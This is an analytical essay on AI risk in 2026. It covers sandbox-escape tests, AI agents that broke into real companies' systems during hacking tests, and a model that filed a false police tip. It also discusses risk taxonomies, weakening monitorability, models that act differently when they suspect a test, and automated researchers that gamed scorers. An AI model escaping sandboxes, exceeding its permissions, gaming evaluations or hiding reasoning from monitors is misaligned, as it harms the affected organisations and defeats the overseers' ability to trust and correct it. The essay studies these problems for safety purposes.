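Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agents can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of what its models do when a sandbox has a flaw. The model gets a routine task that something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Yang Liang's report for the Chinese site DoNews, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic used 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some instructions stressed urgency or asked the model to search for something, but none permitted it to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox protected real systems.

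Anthropic separately counts how often a model reaches outside or tries to, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often it does so without a reasonable justification. The published percentages differ greatly depending on which of these they measure.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it reported that the model was less prone to leave sandboxes than its predecessors (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Yang puts the rate of using outside resources without a reasonable justification at 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

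The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Unjustified use has fallen at least sixteenfold since Mythos 5, but the rate of reaching outside would have fallen less than fivefold even if Mythos 5 had done so in every scenario. A model that only looks at what has been left open is safer than one that takes a password, but in a real network even looking can expose private data.

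These percentages do not measure the chance that Claude will escape in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose tempting situations, deliberately weakened the sandboxes and switched off its products' safeguards. The test also does not show whether a model could break out of a sound sandbox. It is best for comparing models, but even those comparisons require caution because Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested and Anthropic has given little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

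The remedies are simple and seem to work well under test conditions. Instructions that described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission cut attempts to reach outside it by 68% to 96%. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting security holes and an automatic check on each command. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

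### Which steps of the argument the evidence supports

Growing autonomy is the easiest step to establish. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access was routine by then, though the company would have rejected it outright a year earlier.

Anthropic distinguishes how likely an agent is to fail from how much damage a failure could do, and reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. But the possible damage grows with the agents' abilities and access. If failures become a tenth as common but each does twenty times as much damage, the expected harm doubles. Nobody has published figures showing whether likelihood or damage is changing faster.

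The incidents are strong evidence that current training does not fully fix a system's aims. They also suggest that developers can make progress. When Anthropic rebuilt the misconfigured exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so in about 30%. However, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would work. Without that knowledge, a developer cannot tell whether a lower rate of harmful actions will last in the next model.

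The evidence on oversight is more mixed. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. However, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and the cyber filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. Oversight was clearly inadequate in the summer of 2026, but only a comparison of successive models and their monitors could show whether oversight must weaken as models improve.

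No published incident is an irreversible loss of control. That part of the argument remains a forecast.

### "Early warning shots"

At an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Hassabis called the hacks "early warning shots" and said they had not been major because the systems "aren't that powerful yet", according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He added that they could become major in the next year or couple of years if the industry, individual companies and governments did not do more to secure the systems. His own company was also involved. The Indian Express had reported in September that Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests.

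He had been moving towards this view for months. In May he said that the coming year of AI agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" for more powerful systems, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In July he described AI-driven cyber risks in general as "warning shots", and in Dublin he applied the phrase to attacks by agents. He gave the same reasoning in Dublin as in the Bloomberg interview, according to Liu Xiaojie's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *谷歌首席科学家警告* (2026).

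The forecast is hard to test because Hassabis did not define a "major" incident, and if none occurs by the end of 2028, he could reasonably credit the extra security work he asked for. His claim that the harm has been small because the systems are still weak is only partly right. The Hugging Face agents got far into a real company's infrastructure, and the damage stayed limited partly because they were looking for information about a scorer. Equally skilled agents with a more destructive aim could have done more damage.

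At the same summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "safety brakes" that would let people slow or shut off AI systems, especially those that control critical infrastructure, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Such a brake would limit how long a loss of control could last if someone noticed the problem in time to use it.

### Whether the test set-up was to blame

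Many security specialists find all this less alarming. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's first three incidents in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. On this view, the models did roughly what one would expect, because the companies had told them to hack, switched off the safeguards, set some tasks that had no solution and left a route to the internet. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* adds that neither company's models would have hacked anything without prompting, and cites an analyst who suspects Anthropic was showing off.

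The sceptics are right about much of this. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been properly isolated, and the models were pursuing assigned tasks rather than a plan of their own. The Opus 4.7 case fits the sceptics' account particularly well because the instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

Their account explains the attack on Hugging Face less well. The ExploitGym instructions limited each agent to one intended flaw, and many agents recognised that attacking an outside company was beyond their task. A gap in the containment explains how they reached Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it anyway.

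The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar hacking exercise and deliberately left the internet connected, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A configuration error cannot explain these actions, but this was still a hacking test without the usual safeguards, so it answers only part of the objection.

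In a stranger case, testers asked Claude to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Liu reports that the model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, but the site's spam filter blocked it. The instructions had not expressly forbidden submitting forms, so this is a weak example of rule-breaking. It does show a model doing something its testers would not have wanted, even though they had not told it to attack anything.

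Better containment would prevent many such incidents in laboratories. It would help less in the businesses that now use agents, because their own networks contain old passwords, excessive permissions and configuration errors. Agents would probably exploit those mistakes rarely in ordinary work, though the rate is uncertain. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, that unwanted actions aimed at completing a user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That could still mean up to 100 in every million responses, and how much they matter depends on what the agent has permission to do.

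## Whether two categories of risk are enough

Hassabis named the same two dangers in June 2025, eight months before the Delhi summit. He told CNN that he worried about powerful AI reaching bad actors and about a lack of guardrails to keep autonomous models under control (Eadicicco and Stewart, *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*). The BBC paraphrased him as calling these the two "main" threats, so he was not claiming that they cover every harm. But researchers and governments use short lists like this to decide what to work on, so what the list leaves out matters.

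A good classification puts every risk in exactly one category. The two-part list doesn't, partly because "bad actors" refers to a cause of harm and "losing control" refers to an outcome. A criminal could release an agent that nobody can then stop, which would fit both categories. If a navigation system sends an ambulance to the wrong address, and the dispatcher can switch the system off at any time, the harm fits neither.

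### Google DeepMind's four areas

Hassabis's researchers had published a fuller scheme in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) grouped risks by cause, because risks with different causes need different protections.

- Misuse: a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
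- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

A system causes harm "knowingly", in the broad sense used here, if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, where a developer could in principle find it. The system doesn't have to be conscious. A loan model that rejects minority applicants because of a learned bias is therefore misaligned, but a chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

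Shah and colleagues say that the four areas do not cover everything and that they overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. Shah and colleagues would then use the protections against both misuse and misalignment.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a Google DeepMind paper, concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves mistakes and structural risks out of its technical programme. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering should prevent most catastrophic mistakes, with possible exceptions in military use and in research that produces a dangerous technology. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone. Hassabis's two threats are close to misuse and misalignment, so his list looks more like a summary of his company's technical safety work than a full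 survey of AI risks.

### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories of risk. It is the second edition in a series of scientific assessments that governments set up after the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it appeared in the same month as the Delhi summit.

Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary failures of reliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, as well as loss of control. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues examine two of these, the effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. The European Union's AI Act uses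 "systemic risk" differently, for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a single disastrous malfunction could qualify.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for cases with no clear path to regaining control, so the Hugging Face break-in would not count.

The table compares the two schemes with Hassabis's list. The matches are approximate.

| Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Hassabis's two threats |
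|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Included, as "bad actors" |
| Misalignment | Malfunctions, including loss of control | Included if people lose control of the system, otherwise dropped |
| Mistakes | Malfunctions, mainly failures of reliability | Dropped |
| Structural risks | Systemic risks | Dropped, unless "losing control" includes a gradual handover of decisions to AI |

Hassabis's remark to Bloomberg about unintended behaviour, which Deccan Chronicle carried, is broader and would cover many mistakes. Shah and colleagues give the gradual handover in the last row as an example of a structural risk. People could keep giving AI systems more political and economic responsibility until humanity lost control, even if no system ever disobeyed. Hassabis probably did not have this in mind, since he linked the danger to systems becoming more powerful and independent.

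### Structural risks

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step before a harm, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They made the case for a structural view because policymakers might otherwise overlook the pressures that led to that step. Dafoe later co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper.

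Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Historians disagree about whether this helped cause and widen the war. If it did, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence. If it made missile submarines easier to track, a government that feared losing its weapons might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

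Incentives can also help cause an apparent accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

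This crash would not be a structural risk under Shah and colleagues' definition, since one team could have prevented it by leaving the brake on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a way to examine any risk, whereas Shah and colleagues treat structural risks as a separate area. Adding that area to Hassabis's list would not complete it, because competition can also make misuse and loss of control more likely, for example by tempting companies to release models before testing them properly. Hassabis used this kind of argument himself in July 2026, when he described "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* and said that advances were outpacing people's understanding of the technology.

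### Hard cases

Some harms are hard to sort under any of these schemes. Suppose a thief orders an agent to copy a company's customer list, and the agent also deletes the company's backups. The copying is misuse. Nobody asked for the deletion, so it is misalignment, or a mistake if the agent did not realise what it was deleting.

Thieves can also misuse an AI tool that belongs to their victim, as in the Binance theft. The usual defence is to close the attacker's account, but that does not help when the account is the victim's.

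Many systems can also cause harm together while each behaves as designed, which is a structural risk. If hundreds of investment funds use agents that sell when prices fall, their combined sales could cause a crash that no single fund could have prevented. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argues that AGI may arrive as societies of agents more capable than any one model. If that is right, such cases may become more common. The Hugging Face break-in also involved hundreds of agents, but those agents broke their instructions.

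A government that uses obedient AI to entrench itself is harder to classify. Officials might have AI systems watch their opponents and replace police officers who would refuse an unjust order. This is misuse if the term covers any harm that a person intends to cause with AI. But Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the user to act against the developer's intent, which wouldn't be true if a company had built the system for this purpose. Nobody has lost control of the AI either, and its obedience is part of the danger. Shah and colleagues instead mention the entrenchment of dictatorships under structural risks.

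Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that reducing misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. They consider misaligned AGI a catastrophic risk, but they also think people could use aligned AGI to cause a catastrophe, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make this more likely. They do not think the conflict is inevitable, because some approaches to alignment would in principle not increase the risk of misuse. Their argument is a good reason to assess Hassabis's two threats together, since progress on one does not necessarily make people safer overall.

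### What critics of the summit found missing

Many critics of the Delhi summit complained more broadly that discussions of AI risk neglect jobs, bias, surveillance, the concentration of power and environmental harm. They were mostly writing about the summits rather than Hassabis, but the complaint applies to his phrase "the real risks" if he meant mainly the two threats he named in the same interview.

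Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) concentrates on harm by governments. Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at Amnesty, said that facial recognition and automated public services in India had threatened people's privacy and led to discrimination. In 2024 Amnesty documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that excludes thousands of people from help with food, income and housing.

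The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published its objections a month before the summit. It argued that the formal commitments from earlier summits addressed "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and contained much less on labour, competition and children's online safety. It also pointed out that data centres are using land, energy and water in countries where these are already scarce.

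A rough keyword analysis published by Tech Policy Press found that "surveillance", "bias" and "discrimination" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenary sessions on the Delhi agenda. Titles are weak evidence of what people discussed, but *India AI Summit*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reached a similar conclusion about the whole event. It said the agenda did not examine AI as "a system of power" that often distributes risks and benefits unfairly.

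Other critics object to how much influence companies have over the discussion. Deccan Herald reported that, after the Bletchley summit, civil society groups complained that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further. According to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), the journalist Karen Hao warned in Delhi that companies were taking control of what words such as "regulation" mean.

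The economist Daron Acemoglu raises a related problem. He accepts that current models do things misaligned with human objectives, but asks, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" (reproduced in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). Shah and colleagues' scheme has a gap here. They define both misuse and misalignment by the developer's intent, so a harm that the developer wants is neither. It could still be a structural risk, but they leave structural risks out of their programme.

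The AI Now Institute's contrast between present and future harms has become less useful. After the attacks and break-ins of 2026, both of the threats Hassabis named were present risks as well as future ones. The evidence of harm to jobs was less clear. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025 and found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

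Whether a harm gets attention often depends on how severe it is. Shah and colleagues, for example, count bias as misalignment but limit their paper to severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They exclude harms that happen regularly, such as crashes of self-driving cars. An automated welfare system that wrongly turns people away would almost certainly fall below this threshold, even if it affected thousands.

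Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their subject in 2026, dropping the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They intend their work to complement broader assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is reasonable, provided that governments pay attention to the other assessments too.

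### The case for a short list

Shah and colleagues defend their narrow focus by arguing that it is unacceptable to wait for a catastrophe in order to learn from it. For most other risks, which they accept "are also important", they recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then tighten safeguards. A short list also matches what an AI laboratory can do, because its engineers can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen but cannot decide how a country should support workers who lose their jobs.

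This is a good argument for a research programme but a weaker guide to regulation, which Hassabis was discussing when he mentioned "the real risks". Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks largely because a developer can't create the institutions needed to deal with them. Governments can, so the same reasoning suggests that regulators should give these risks more attention. Observing a harm also helps only if somebody acts on it. Amnesty published its findings on Telangana in 2024 and was still calling for binding rules when the Delhi summit ended.

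Hassabis has addressed the economic questions on other occasions. In 2025 he told CNN that "new, even better jobs" usually replace some of those that a technology removes, but added, "We'll see if that happens this time." He also said society would have to find a way of "distributing all the additional productivity that AI will produce in the economy". In his July 2026 essay he asked "what sorts of new economic models" people would need, what values they would want to live by, and what would give their lives meaning and purpose. He wrote that these questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone".

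The essay puts these questions after the technical ones, introducing them with "Even if we solve these hard technical challenges". That order makes sense for the "post-scarcity world" Hassabis describes, which does not yet exist, but less so for surveillance or the concentration of power, which governments and companies are already shaping. The essay does not discuss surveillance, bias or AI's energy use. Surveillance is an awkward subject for his company because, as Eadicicco and Stewart noted, Google removed from its published principles in February 2025 a pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance.

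Google DeepMind funds research on the economic questions. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026), two of its economists, evaluated eleven policies for managing disruption from AI. A related paper from the company, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures and favours a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reports that in September the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for its own and outside researchers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, its subjects range from safety to giving everyone a stake in economic growth from AI. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the company ignores jobs, but a weaker answer to the complaint about power, because the institute belongs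 to one of the companies whose influence the critics want to limit.

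## The case for urgent safety research

Hassabis told the BBC that research into AI threats was urgent, but the published interview does not include his reasons. He set them out in his July 2026 essay, where he called AGI "probably only a few short years away" and wrote that advances were outpacing understanding of the technology. He was confident that people could solve the technical problems, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He thought neither the field nor wider society was doing so.

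Hassabis argues, roughly, that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to understand and control them, and that systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may arrive within a few years. Because research takes time to produce methods that engineers can use, he reasons that it has to grow now or it will come too late. The argument assumes that more research would lead to better protection. Hassabis supports that assumption mainly with his belief in human ingenuity, but there is now some experimental evidence for it.

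### Whether understanding is falling behind

Nobody can measure capability and understanding on the same scale, so it is hard to test directly whether one is growing faster. But researchers can check whether particular methods of oversight still work as models improve. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) predicted that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI researchers (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), then tracked the properties of frontier models that let people catch misbehaviour. By December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

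One reason for urgent safety research is that models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who checks a model by reading its reasoning therefore sees less of how it reached its answer.

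Other protections have improved. Before the Delhi summit, AISI measured how long its testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could still get past every system's safeguards, and protection varied between companies.

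Developers seem to have become better at preventing known kinds of bad behaviour but worse at noticing new ones. Hassabis's premise is therefore stronger for loss of control than for misuse, where a harmful request is often easier to recognise.

### How near AGI is

The date of AGI is the least certain part of the argument, and Hassabis conceded in July that "even the experts disagree" about what will happen. AGI could arrive sooner if AI systems took over the work of developing their successors. In September, before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) assessed whether it could do this. METR found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

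The case for research does not depend much on exactly when AGI arrives. The attacks and break-ins of 2026 involved systems that fall short of Hassabis's definition of AGI. If AGI is 20 years away instead of four, governments and companies that act now will have spent some money early, including some on studying models no longer in use. If it is four years away and they wait, they can't recover the lost time. This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show how much to spend or how much of what researchers learn from today's models will apply to later ones.

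### Four kinds of safety research

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model can do something harmful, such as exploit a flaw in software or help a beginner make a pathogen. Testers set a task, supply the tools and count the successes, ideally comparing the results with those of people working without the model. A developer can learn from the results that a model needs stronger safeguards against misuse before release, or that an agent could break out of its sandbox.

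Evaluations don't make a model safer by themselves, and they can be dangerous to run. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

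Alignment training changes how a model behaves. Developers typically collect examples of good behaviour, or pairs of better and worse answers, and adjust the model's parameters to make the preferred behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the aim for its models as "helpful, harmless, and honest". Such training can teach a model to refuse a criminal's request, which reduces misuse, or to stop when it lacks permission, which reduces the danger of losing control of it. Its main weakness is that developers can only reward behaviour they can recognise.

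Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings. A language model passes text through many layers of calculation, each of which produces a long list of numbers. One technique, the Jacobian lens, translates those numbers into the concepts they represent. It estimates how small changes at one layer affect later output, averaged over many positions in the text. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the lens might pick up "Texas" even though the model's answer is only "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest data and more reliably reveals a model's intermediate reasoning steps. Interpretability is most useful against loss of control, because it could expose an aim that never appears in a model's output.

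Developers monitor models while they are in use, commonly by having one frontier model review another's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it causes harm, as described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A monitor can look for an agent exceeding its instructions or a user planning a crime. It offers little protection against someone who runs an open-weight model privately. Many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

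### Researchers and money

Reliable current totals for the staff and spending of AI safety research are hard to find. It is also unclear which work counts, because the same engineer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary ones. Claims that the field has too few people therefore rest mostly on what researchers say about their own work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that progress on alignment was "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They were introducing AI agents to fill that gap, so they had some reason to stress it.

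AISI describes itself as the largest government team in the world for AI safety and security research. It also supports alignment research through the Alignment Project, a funding programme that was running around the time of the Delhi summit. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the project under "targeted research investment". Public programmes like this matter partly because they can fund research that no company has a commercial reason to do.

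### AI agents as alignment researchers

If AI agents could do safety research themselves, a shortage of people would matter less. Wen and colleagues gave agents one open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results, and they outperformed human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the approach on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, made-up facts, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. A separate program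 scored the result, and the agents shared their findings.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Suppose a model tells the truth in 60% of cases before training and 90% after. The method has closed 30 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 75% of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring the others.

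Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

The comparison with people is less impressive than those two numbers suggest. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing a method. Unlike the agents, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it somewhat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

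An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person. But five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not far below the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, and the agents also needed computing power to train the models. The agents could try far more ideas for that money.

The fixes may also have made the models worse at following precise instructions. According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but scores on a test of this ability fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. Each drop was within the test's margin of error, and the test could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. Still, the fact that scores fell in all ten cases suggests that the decline was real.

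Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that agents proposed, or 2.4%. Most of these agents re-ran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, while others copied a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a plan that the rules prohibited. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn, however, that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

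They also ran an early test closer to the situation Hassabis worries about, in which people rely on one AI system to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is a strong result for such a short effort, but Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

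All this work concerned failures that a program can score. Much safety research can't be scored this way, so someone has to judge whether an idea is good. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply there, where flawed human judgement could let an AI researcher's errors go undetected.

Agents can therefore already speed up the search for solutions to well-defined problems, but people still have to decide which problems and results matter. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests connecting the two kinds of work by having automated researchers first do experiments whose results people can check, including experiments on how to evaluate research. People could then use the improved evaluation methods to judge harder work. The essay adds that this becomes more difficult if the AI researchers might be scheming against the people who rely on them.

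### Interpretability with shorter deadlines

Interpretability is an example of research that has taken longer than its supporters hoped. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking a model into parts and describing how they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said the team had shifted towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

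Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) described a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems where the team could measure progress.

Lindsey says the change is partly a response to urgent needs. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it broke into a real system, and models' written reasoning is becoming a less useful guide. The new priorities make sense if powerful systems are only a few years away, but they leave fewer people working towards a full explanation of a model, which would be the best evidence that it has no hidden aims.

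### Whether research helps if development does not slow

Suppose a company releases a new model every six months, and its researchers need nine months to find and fix a new kind of failure. Each fix is ready three months after the next model comes out. If extra staff cut the work to five months, the fix will be ready before the next release. If competition then shortens the gap between releases to three months, the fix will again come too late.

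A late fix is still useful if the failure persists and the same method works on the next model. Chen and colleagues' tests of fixes on larger models suggest that this can happen. So even at the current pace, more research helps with lasting problems such as deception or sycophancy. It helps much less with failures that first appear in a more capable model, because researchers can't study them until that model exists.

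Automation does not remove this difficulty, since it can speed up both alignment and capability work. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and observing them reliably could take many long runs.

Hassabis asks for time as well as research, and his July essay allows for a coordinated slowdown among leading laboratories. A month earlier he had described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom", according to Stanford GSB (2026). More research is worthwhile even without a slowdown, but it can't guarantee that understanding will catch up.

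### Models that suspect a test

Much of the evidence about safety comes from tests, and frontier models increasingly recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Some models not only consider the possibility that they are being tested but also behave differently because of it. Suppose, for example, that a model breaks the rules in 10% of runs when it believes a situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half the runs, testers will measure a rate of 5.5%. If its successor breaks the rules at the same two rates but suspects a test in 90% of runs, they will measure 1.9%. The new model will look almost three times as safe, but it will still break the rules in 10% of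 runs in real use, where it doesn't suspect a test.

A small experiment in November suggests that a model can cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work "very tentative".

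Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in its writing. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scores it. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had affected a specific choice, according to cheema. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are not comparable with AISI's 96%, which counts runs where the model merely considered whether it was being tested.

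A model that believes it is being tested may behave better, but it can also become more reckless. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, models harmed real companies while treating them as part of a simulation.

Evaluation awareness makes it harder to tell whether training is working. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model when they studied the incident in AISI's hacking test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that by June, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months.

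Researchers can respond by making tests more realistic, comparing a model's behaviour with and without signs of a test, and reading its internal activity. None of these fully solves the problem. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave as one limitation of its safety case that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Objections to research by AI companies

Companies do much of this research on their own products, and they can choose which tests to run, which results to publish and which outsiders to give access. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before release, but the episode suggests how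 much an outside tester depends on a company's permission.

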